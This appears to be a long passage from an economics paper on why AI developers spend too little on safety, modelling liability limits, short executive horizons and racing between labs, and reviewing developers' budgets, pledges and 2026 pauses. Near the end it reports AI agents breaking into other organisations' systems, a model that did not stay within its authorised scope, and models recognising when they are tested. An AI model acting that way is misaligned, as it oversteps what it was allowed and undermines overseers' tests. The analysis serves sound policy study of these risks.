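Andreessen's argument about delay is stronger against a pause than against spending more on safety. Suppose people gained $400 billion a year from a new generation of AI, beyond what they paid for it. If every developer delayed its release by three months, people would lose $100 billion. To justify that loss, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by at least half a percentage point. In the running example, the chance is only 0.2 percent when the developer spends $4.6 billion on safety, so even a delay that eliminated the risk would cost more than it saved. Spending another $6 billion on safety without delaying the release would reduce society's expected loss by $38 billion.

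If the remaining risk were 5 percent, and three months of testing would remove a fifth of it, the delay would instead be worth $200 billion to society, twice its cost. The calculation should include the lives saved by earlier medicines, as Andreessen says, but also the lives that a catastrophe would take. His case against delay therefore depends on the risk being small, which his argument about AI's benefits can't establish.

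## How much each source contributes, and how they interact

The causes of low safety spending are hard to rank because each one makes the others worse. The level of risk also affects which cause matters most.

The running example can combine three of them. The developer can lose only its own $1 trillion. Its chief executive counts 33 percent of that, because the catastrophe is five years away. Each dollar of safety spending also costs another dollar of expected prize, because it delays the next model. The developer then spends

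2 ln(0.02 × 1,000 × 0.33 / (2 × 2))

or $1.0 billion, instead of the socially optimal $10.6 billion. The chance of catastrophe is 1.2 percent instead of 0.01 percent, and society's expected loss is $244 billion instead of $2 billion. The last three columns show how much of that extra loss would disappear if one cause were removed before the other two, after them, or on average over every possible order.

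| Cause | Cut in safety spending ($ billion) | Multiplies the risk by | Share of extra loss if removed first | If removed last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited assets | 6.0 | 20 | 96% | 16% | 50% |
| Short horizon | 2.2 | 3.1 | 68% | 2% | 29% |
| Race | 1.4 | 2 | 50% | 1% | 20% |

The cuts in spending total $9.6 billion regardless of the order in which the problems are counted, but their effects on risk multiply. A race that doubles the risk costs society only $2 billion if it's the only problem, because the risk it doubles is tiny. When the other two problems are already present, the same race costs $122 billion. Its share of the extra loss can therefore correctly be put at 1 percent or 50 percent, depending on whether it is counted first or last.

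Limited assets come first in this table because of the numbers in the example. If the catastrophe cost $2 trillion instead of $20 trillion, limited assets would only double the risk, just as the race does. If society discounted losses by 3 percent a year, about $0.3 billion of the spending cut caused by the short horizon would be justified. A fourth problem could easily eliminate the remaining $1.0 billion of spending, and debts of $390 billion would be enough to do so.

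### Why three labs race in Gan's model

Gan separates the reasons labs develop AI too quickly, rather than the reasons they spend too little on safety. The model has three identical labs and covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If each lab puts half of its compute into capability research, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

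Part of the danger comes from having a powerful model in use, and it grows with every month of use. The rest comes from training a more powerful model, and depends on how far capabilities advance rather than how long that takes. Safety research reduces both. At the usual rate, a year of research cuts all later danger by 64 percent. Slowing down exposes the labs to danger for longer, but they also know more about safety at each stage. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

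Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance means H = 1.39. A lab will delay another month only if doing so lowers H enough to make up for arriving later.

Arriving a month later costs a lab 0.25 percent of its value, because Gan discounts profits by 3 percent a year. The delay also lowers the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. The prize is three times as large as the value each lab has whether or not it wins, so the lower chance costs the lab about another 2.5 percent. In total, the delay costs the lab about 2.75 percent of its value.

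One lab's delay lowers the risk to all three labs equally, but the lab counts only its own benefit. The delay must therefore lower H by three times 0.0275, or about 0.083, summed over the three labs. Gan calls this 8.3 percent a month and writes it as

r + (N − 1)r + (N − 1)κπ

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The contest's strength is κ, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, or 1.08. The three terms are 0.25 percent for discounting, 0.50 percent for the harm to other labs and 7.5 percent for the contest. If the labs could set a common pace, nobody's odds would change, and they would accept any month of delay that was worth 0.25 percent.

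The 7.5 percent overstates how much the contest would matter alone. It is three times the 2.5 percent that a lab loses in odds from a month's delay, and it is that large only because the lab ignores the harm to its rivals. If the lab counted that harm, the contest would add 2.5 percent. The other 5 percent comes from the combination of the contest and the ignored harm.

### How much of the risk the contest explains

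The table shows what happens in Gan's model when the labs stop competing for the prize, start counting the harm to each other, or both. Its 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| How the labs choose their speed | What a month of delay must be worth | Compute for capability research | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
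| They race but count the harm their own research does to rivals | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| They choose separately, and speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| They follow a common rule that maximizes joint profit | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of this gap that the contest explains depends on which problem is fixed first. If the contest ends first, the chance falls by 63 points, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap. If the labs first start counting the harm to their rivals, the chance falls by 42 points, and ending the contest then removes only the other 27, or 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The labs put half of their compute into capability research only when both problems are present.

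The contest explains less of the gap when AI is less dangerous, because labs then have less reason to slow down even without a contest. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if it is removed before harm to rivals and 20 percent if it is removed after. The average is 44 percent, which makes harm to rivals the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe is about 12 percent, the contest explains none of the gap.

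Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent. The 75 and 25 percent figures are for development at full speed, so they should be higher than an estimate that allows for some restraint. Even so, someone who accepts the researchers' estimates has little reason to accept Gan's 91 percent.

### Why these shares don't rank the race against liability

The figures of 18 months, 75 percent and three companies come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals. The group gives them "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty". The model shows what would follow if these guesses were right.

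The size of the contest is also partly an assumption. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, then sets the contest's strength to match. This attributes to the contest any speed that discounting and harm to rivals can't explain. With a contest half as strong, the labs would put only 8 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

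An impatient or overconfident lab could move at the same speed as one in a fierce contest, and Gan's method can't distinguish between them. The chief executive in the running example discounts future gains by 20 percent a year, or about 1.9 percent a month. If that rate replaced Gan's 0.25 percent, discounting and harm to rivals would account for 5.6 of the 8.3 percent, leaving only 2.7 for the contest. Similarly, if overconfident labs believed that the cumulative hazard was half its true size, the contest would have to account for only 3.4 percent.

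More importantly, the model leaves out harm to outsiders, because its common rule maximizes only the developers' joint profit. In the running example, Gan's comparison covers only the gap between the $3.2 billion that a developer spends in the race and the $6.8 billion that maximizes joint profit. The remaining $3.8 billion gap to the social optimum is due to harm that the developers could never pay for. The model also holds safety research at 5 percent of compute, so it can explain how fast developers move but not how much they spend on safety. Even with perfect inputs, it couldn't show whether the race reduces safety spending more than limited assets do.

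A rough comparison suggests that limited assets matter more than the contest. In the running example, limited assets make the developer count a twentieth of the harm. In Gan's model, the contest multiplies a lab's loss from a month of delay by 11 if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and by 2.3 if it is 25 percent. But if the catastrophe cost $10 trillion instead of $20 trillion, the developer would count a tenth of the harm, and the contest could matter more at the 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

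### How safer labs race harder

In the same model, a remedy for one problem can worsen another. When safety research becomes more productive, racing labs speed up, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Requiring more safety research has a similar drawback. Requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety would lower the chance of catastrophe in the race from 75 to 54 percent, while a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

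In that case the racing labs put the other 75 percent of their compute into capability research and serve no customers. No real company would do this. The model produces this result because it leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race, so it probably overstates how much they would speed up.

In a companion paper, Gan considers a single lab that isn't allowed to speed up. A regulator makes it move compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal service. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the less dangerous case. Of the rules tested, the best one that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. More safety research can therefore reduce risk substantially by itself if the developer can't respond by speeding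 up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives more reason for optimism, because it finds that faster safety progress makes pacing easier. But Fudenberg and Koh show that even very fast progress doesn't guarantee pacing. Patience also helps, because a patient firm puts more weight on the future profits that a catastrophe would end. Lengthening executives' horizons could therefore weaken the race as well as raise safety spending directly.

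### What one lab's restraint achieves

In Gan's model, if one lab slows to the pace of the common rule while the other two remain free to choose, those two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Most of that drop comes from the restrained lab itself. If the other two hadn't reacted, the chance would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because one of the three sources of danger had almost disappeared. If the lab made a small cut instead, its rivals wouldn't react in Gan's main case, where the prize is exactly three times each lab's other value. They would slow down only if the prize were larger, and would speed up if it were smaller.

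These labs choose one pace for the whole period, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down. The 27 percent may therefore be too pessimistic for companies that can watch each other and respond. But a lab that slows down alone has no guarantee that its rivals will respond that way, and it gives up much of its chance of winning.

### Combining liability with a smaller prize

Liability can slow a race when only the player that deploys first faces the loss. Tan proposes that whoever deploys AGI should post money in advance and lose it if the system is unsafe. In Tan's model, a catastrophe that hurts both players equally doesn't slow the race, because the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following.

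In the earlier example, where a failure would cost each player $1 trillion, a player preferred to lead once AGI was worth $250 billion. A deposit of $500 billion would raise that threshold to $1 trillion. Giving the follower a quarter of AGI's value instead would raise it to $500 billion. Doing both would raise it to $2 trillion, because the effects multiply.

A deposit alone would have to be $2 trillion, twice what each player would lose, to reach the level that is best for the two players together. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Tan also describes a harsher version, in which a player loses the deposit for any release without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. By the same algebra, $1.2 trillion would then be enough. But someone would have to be able to tell whether an AGI was safe, and Tan agrees that liability depends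 on this kind of verification.

### Publishing capability findings

Gan finds that if each lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. All three would work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and the contest would end. A lab's research would also bring everyone's arrival forward and raise everyone's risk in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh the whole extra danger to itself against the whole benefit of arriving sooner.

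This works only if publication is complete and immediate. Using Gan's numbers, a lab that held back its findings for three months would improve its odds against each rival by about 25 percent. Labs would also want to move their best research outside the shared pool. Gan leaves out foreign companies, which could use the findings without publishing their own.

The model also assumes that the prize stays the same size when every lab knows the same things. In practice, sharing everything would probably shrink the prize, which might slow research further but would also leave developers with less to lose in a catastrophe. Publication could spread dangerous capabilities to small companies that couldn't pay for the harm they caused. It would therefore help with the race but make the liability problem worse.

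AI Futures Project proposes a narrower use of publication, in which regulators require companies to spend perhaps 25 percent of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used that compute for capability research would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its rivals, so regulators wouldn't have to decide which projects were really about safety. The group would start at about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capability research. Companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, so auditors could approve exceptions.

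The knowledge spillover that normally discourages safety research would help enforce the rule. The proposal also reserves at least 70 percent of compute for customers, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, limiting every developer's capability research to 5 percent would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, even without the extra safety research.

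### Choosing between remedies

The choice of remedy depends partly on which combination of problems each one fixes. The table starts from the combined example, in which limited assets, a short horizon and the race all reduce safety spending.

| What changes | Safety spending ($ billion) | Chance of catastrophe | Society's expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.2% | 244 |
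| The race ends | 2.4 | 0.6% | 122 |
| The chief executive counts the developer's whole loss | 3.2 | 0.4% | 80 |
| The developer could and would pay for all the harm, five years from now | 7.0 | 0.06% | 12 |
| The developer pays a fee in advance equal to society's expected loss | 9.2 | 0.02% | 4 |
| All three problems disappear | 10.6 | 0.01% | 2 |

Anyone who mainly blames limited assets for the shortfall should prefer a fee charged in advance, as Trout proposed. In the table, the fee does better than liability because an impatient executive has to pay it now, but it works only if the government can estimate the risk well.

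Someone who blames short horizons might favor directors who don't depend on the next funding round, while someone who blames the race between developers should want a common limit on how fast they move. If the problem is that rivals benefit from a developer's safety research, publicly funding that research is a more direct answer. Those who think customers and reputation already provide enough incentive would prefer to do little.

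Policymakers don't need to settle this argument before acting. In the combined example, ending the race saves society about $120 billion, even though the race is the smallest of the three problems. The ranking matters more when one remedy interferes with another.

The clearest conflict is with competition policy. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare. But a merger would leave customers with fewer choices, and even a merged developer worth $3 trillion couldn't pay for a $20 trillion catastrophe. A common limit on research keeps the labs separate, but it requires rivals to agree on how fast to develop their products. Gan notes that American competition authorities judge joint research ventures and standards case by case, weighing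 the benefits against the harm to competition.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer could sometimes help. This is compatible with Gan's result that adding labs increases the danger, because that result assumes every added lab races like the others. Even a public lab that held back might make private labs hurry if they expected it to take a share of the prize. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing a careful private developer can also backfire when it is only somewhat more careful than its rivals.

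Reducing the prize also weakens the developer's incentive to spend on safety. If a windfall clause gave 30 percent of the developer's value to the public, the developer would have only $700 billion to lose, which would cut its safety spending by $0.7 billion. The clause would raise spending overall only if it also reduced the full cost of a dollar of safety spending from $2 to less than $1.40. Sharing the prize among rivals avoids most of this problem, because an average developer gains as much from the others' success as it gives up from its own.

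### What would settle the ranking

The cost of delay is probably the easiest quantity to measure. In Gan's contest, being a month late lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, a loss worth $10 billion if the prize is worth $600 billion. If a month of testing costs $5 billion, each dollar of testing costs the developer $3 once the delay is included, and the race reduces safety spending by $2.2 billion. If the month of testing costs only $500 million, each dollar costs $21, and a developer worth $1 trillion wouldn't pay for it at all. Sales data from before and after a delayed release could show how many customers a developer loses, especially if a rival released a similar model in the meantime.

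The kinds of safety work that developers neglect would also help show which source is responsible. The race discourages work that delays a release, but not security or monitoring that can continue while a model is on sale. If developers do plenty of security and monitoring but too little testing before release, the race is a likely cause. Limited assets discourage every kind of work against catastrophes, but they don't weaken the incentive to prevent harms that a company can afford to pay for.

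An impatient manager would neglect precautions against distant dangers even if those precautions caused no delay. If knowledge spillovers were the main problem, developers would test and guard their own models well but do little research that others could use. Several of these patterns could appear at once, and none would be visible in a safety budget reported as a single figure.

To measure them, outsiders would need spending figures broken down by purpose, including how long each kind of work delayed a release. Gan notes that cloud providers can already tell whether customers are training a model or running one, but that telling safety research from capability research is much harder. Auditors would therefore need to see the projects themselves.

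Spending figures don't measure how large a catastrophe would be or how much each extra dollar reduces its probability. Near misses and tests of dangerous behavior could help estimate the probability, but the size of the loss is harder to estimate. In the running example, that size determines whether limited assets multiply the risk by 2 or by 20. People who imagine very different disasters may therefore still disagree about the main cause, even if they agree on how much developers lose by waiting.

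## What developers' spending and conduct show

Economists can estimate what society should spend on AI safety without predicting the economic damage from a catastrophe. Jones starts from the value of around $10 million that American agencies put on preventing a death. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. During the coronavirus pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount, but the response suggests people will pay a lot to avoid a risk no larger than the one many AI experts expect.

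### From the value of a life to a safety budget

The amount people would pay to remove a risk isn't the amount they should spend on it, because the spending may not work. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so valuing a life at $10 million makes V about 180. With a 1 percent risk and a deliberately low η of 0.01, the right side comes to 1.8 percent, and the best share of income to spend is about the same.

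Jones's full model gives a much larger optimal budget, 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years before the risk arrives. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The budget is larger mainly because η is 0.275 at this level of spending instead of 0.01. The table changes one assumption at a time.

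| Assumption | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
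| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The best safety budget is smaller when spending works badly, because the money achieves little, and also when it works very well, because a smaller amount is enough.

Jones also drew random values for his main assumptions ten million times. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws. But in 33 percent of them it was zero, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, an initial risk of 0.1 percent would be low enough to make the best budget zero. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

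Growiec and Prettner get a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that a benevolent planner would permanently give up at least 10 percent of consumption to avoid the risk, even using estimates of it as low as those of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of the danger. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But they compare a risky future with a completely safe one, so 10 percent is the value of eliminating the risk entirely. How much to spend also depends on how far the spending would reduce the risk.

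Money reduces risk far more effectively in the running example than in Jones's baseline. In the running example, $1.39 billion halves the risk. In Jones's baseline, halving just the avoidable part takes a year of American GDP, or about $29 trillion, roughly 20,000 times as much. Jones values the avoidable risk at about 60 percent of a year's GDP, or $17 trillion. If money worked as well as it does in the running example, the best total for the whole decade would be 2 ln(17,000 / 2), or $18 billion. On Jones's assumption, it's about $4.6 trillion a year, or $46 trillion over the decade. People who agree completely about the danger can therefore disagree about the right budget by a factor of more than 2,000.

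### What Anthropic's 6 percent includes

The most direct figure on a developer's safety spending comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that about 6 percent of its AI research compute went to safety work. The estimate covers one week, July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

News reports also give a figure of 12 percent but disagree about what it measures. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes it as safety's share of the research that AI carries out. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research compute that goes to AI-driven research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports a range of 6 to 12 percent for "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. The 6 percent figure is safer to use.

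Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that was for research, and the July week was typical, safety used roughly $390 million of compute in six months, or $0.8 billion a year. That would be 4.4 percent of Anthropic's total compute, close to the 5 percent in Gan's reference case.

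Anthropic's $0.8 billion a year would be small by one benchmark and large by another. It would be 0.3 percent of $290 billion, which is about one percent of American GDP. But if $18 billion over ten years were enough for the whole country, Anthropic alone would be on course to pay for almost half. Gan also cites a 2024 article in *Science*, by Yoshua Bengio and others, that called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is far below that, though a fixed share doesn't reflect what an additional dollar would achieve.

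### Why the figure is a poor guide to the gap

The estimate covers only compute, leaving out the salaries of safety staff and the sales Anthropic loses by delaying releases, which could easily be larger. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter. If a one-month delay lost it 7 percent of a month's sales, the lost revenue would be as large as six months of spending on safety compute. As Gan notes, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep up, but the cost of doing so would be hard to estimate.

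The boundary between safety and capability research is also partly arbitrary. Soni reports that Anthropic classified work as capability research if it advanced both equally, which makes 6 percent a conservative figure. If another 20 percent of research compute served both purposes, a company could report anything from 6 to 26 percent without changing what it did. Comparing two developers' figures would be of little use unless both classified such work by the same rule.

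Gan adds that Anthropic based its estimate on best-effort labels. The company manages its compute as a single pool, which it plans and assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, are even less detailed. Those Gan cites put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. These figures include some safety work but don't list it separately.

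Anthropic may also be unusual because it is a public benefit corporation. If its managers take their duty to outsiders seriously, they already count some harm that a purely commercial developer would ignore, so the commercial developer would spend less on safety.

Even an exact figure for Anthropic's total safety spending would not show the value of the next dollar, which matters most. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that customers have historically wanted more compute than it had available, and that its strategy prioritizes frontier research. Gan infers that Anthropic values the last unit of research compute above the revenue that unit would earn from customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. Safety researchers need the same chips, so using compute for safety gives up more value than Anthropic's accounts show. This is consistent with the race account.

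In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on slowing down. Those numbers include its allocation of compute, but Anthropic may have been thinking mainly of how much research AI does.

### Promises about compute and pausing

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on alignment research for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, over four years. Gan notes that the promise did not cover compute secured later. If OpenAI's compute then doubled every year, the promised amount would be less than 4 percent of everything it used over the four years.

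OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned, and said it was spreading the work across other teams. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

The race and short-horizon accounts both explain this easily. Chips used for long-term research could be training the next product, and the team was working on a danger that seemed years away. OpenAI may also have decided that the research was less promising than it had hoped, in which case moving the chips elsewhere might have been right for society too. Nobody outside the company can tell, because OpenAI published no figures on how it used the chips it had promised.

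The episode is some evidence against the view that reputation keeps developers careful. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion by October 2025, so investors didn't abandon it over the pledge. It probably lost staff instead.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, since the leading team in that model can take more precautions the further ahead it is. Limited assets don't explain why the policy depends on a lead, because a catastrophe would ruin Anthropic's owners with or without one.

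A more generous reading is that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, so pausing alone could hand its customers to a developer that takes more risks. But every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and Anthropic decides what counts as a significant lead. Anthropic may also never have kept the old pledge under pressure, and the new policy may just be a more honest description of what it would have done anyway.

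Its prospectus follows the same pattern. thezvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other developers do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Working with evaluators takes some staff time and means giving up some secrecy, while slowing down alone could weaken Anthropic's competitive position. thezvi also thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, it presumably expects investors to dislike those sacrifices.

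### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI announced in August that it had put a two-week pause on training aimed at deployment, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and, according to the Indian Express, also delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

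After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

These decisions may have cost far more than any safety research. In the contest for a $600 billion prize, arriving a month late costs a developer about $10 billion, so a two-week delay would cost about $5 billion. That is more than the $4.6 billion of safety spending that is privately optimal in the running example. The cost would be lower if OpenAI's staff used the two weeks to prepare the next training run, or if its rivals were slowing down at the same time.

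A company would spend more on safety after bad news even if it had been spending exactly the right amount, so an increase after an incident doesn't show that the companies had been spending too little. Suppose an incident taught everyone in the running example that the initial chance of catastrophe was 4 percent instead of 2. The developer's private optimum would rise from $4.6 billion to $6.0 billion, and the social optimum from $10.6 billion to $12.0 billion. Both would rise by $1.4 billion, so the gap between them would stay the same.

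The pauses also fit the reputation account. After an incident, customers, journalists and politicians may watch a company more closely, so another failure would do it more harm. The company would then spend more on safety even if it had learned nothing new about the risk. How long the extra precautions last might show which explanation is right. They should last until somebody fixes the problem if the companies learned that their models were more dangerous than they had thought, but fade as attention fades if the companies were mainly responding to it.

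OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it will sometimes give up a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do so to reduce catastrophic risk. Customers also dislike software that does things they haven't authorized, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same decision.

The same is true of Anthropic's decision to move about 150 engineers, or about 3 percent of its roughly 5,300 employees, to security, reliability and privacy work. At thezvi's figure of $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee, they would account for about $1 billion a year, though moving them could cost much less. Sceptics expect companies to do this kind of safety work anyway, since they keep most of its benefits.

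Developers also took some costly precautions before the incidents. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That year, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the most serious risks. Most of these measures were voluntary, so developers evidently have some private reason to take precautions against catastrophes. But spending at a private optimum of $4.6 billion would also pay for voluntary precautions, though fewer than the social optimum requires.

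### Asking for rules and signing an accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI developer, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Ghaffary, he called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown to allow more time for safety research. He said directly that companies are going too fast, which fits the race account, in which each company would slow down if the others had to. His position also fits self-interest, since regulation can protect the companies that already lead the market.

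Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) describes the release as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI. The release also fits both readings, since a company caught in a race would behave this way, and so would one that had no intention of slowing down.

Other executives wanted less from the government. Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely, and Mark Zuckerberg recommended independent evaluators and advisers. Altman's position is harder to interpret because OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules a few days earlier. Companies could pace themselves without a government, as Altman and Huang suggested, only if the risk is in the range where Fudenberg and Koh find that voluntary pacing can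 last. Huang also has a commercial reason to prefer voluntary limits, because Nvidia sells more chips when developers hurry. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, so executives could ask for rules with less risk of having to follow them.

Companies have to be more careful in a prospectus than in an essay, because investors can sue over false statements. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It also says damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia. This supports the premise of the liability account, but it doesn't show that Anthropic spends less on safety as a result. Lawyers also have a reason to list every conceivable danger, since investors can't easily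 complain later about a risk the company disclosed.

Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Each company promised internal controls, independent auditors to assess those controls, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and, as Gan points out, does not specify how much compute should go to safety research.

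The race account would predict an accord like this. Auditors cost every company roughly the same and delay nobody much, whereas a minimum safety budget or a limit on development speed would affect who wins. The companies may also have signed to avoid stricter laws. The auditors could still make a difference if they let each company see that its rivals were keeping to a safe pace, but the signatories haven't agreed on a pace.

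### Data that would allow a real test

Audited safety budgets would be the most useful addition. Anthropic has proposed that developers report how they divide their compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures. It believes any leading developer could reproduce its measure of how much research AI does and have a third party validate the result, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Developers could report their safety budgets and have them validated in the same way. Auditors would need figures for a whole year, not a week, and should report work that serves both safety and capability as a separate category. The budgets should also include salaries and an estimate of what each delay cost.

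Judging whether developers stop testing too early would require records of what each extra month of testing finds, as well as budgets. Suppose testers find 40 serious faults in a new model in the first month, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. If the number kept halving each month, about 10 more faults would remain when the developer released the model after three months. Regulators could then compare the harm those faults might do with the cost of waiting. The method would work better for common faults than for catastrophic ones. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so a falling count could be misleading.

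A change in liability law would test the liability account more directly, much as the *Bestfoods* decision did for polluters. Suppose a developer's model has a 50 percent chance of enabling $10 billion of fraud, and safety spending works as well against fraud as against catastrophe in the running example. If a new law made the developer pay for all of the fraud instead of half, the developer would raise its spending on fraud prevention from $0.4 billion to $1.8 billion. It would keep its budget for preventing catastrophe at $4.6 billion, because a catastrophe already costs it everything it has. If spending on catastrophe prevention rose just as sharply, limited assets would be a less convincing explanation for the gap.

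Researchers would need accounts from before and after the law, and preferably from similar companies that it didn't cover. The leading developers sell almost everywhere, so comparing states or countries may not work. If a law applied only to companies above a certain size, researchers could compare those just above and just below the threshold, though these might not be the companies that matter most.

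The race account is easiest to test when one developer unexpectedly falls behind, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In the following weeks, thezvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best model available. If competition had been forcing Anthropic to hurry, we should expect it to have tested its next model for longer than the previous ones. Anthropic could check this from its own records.
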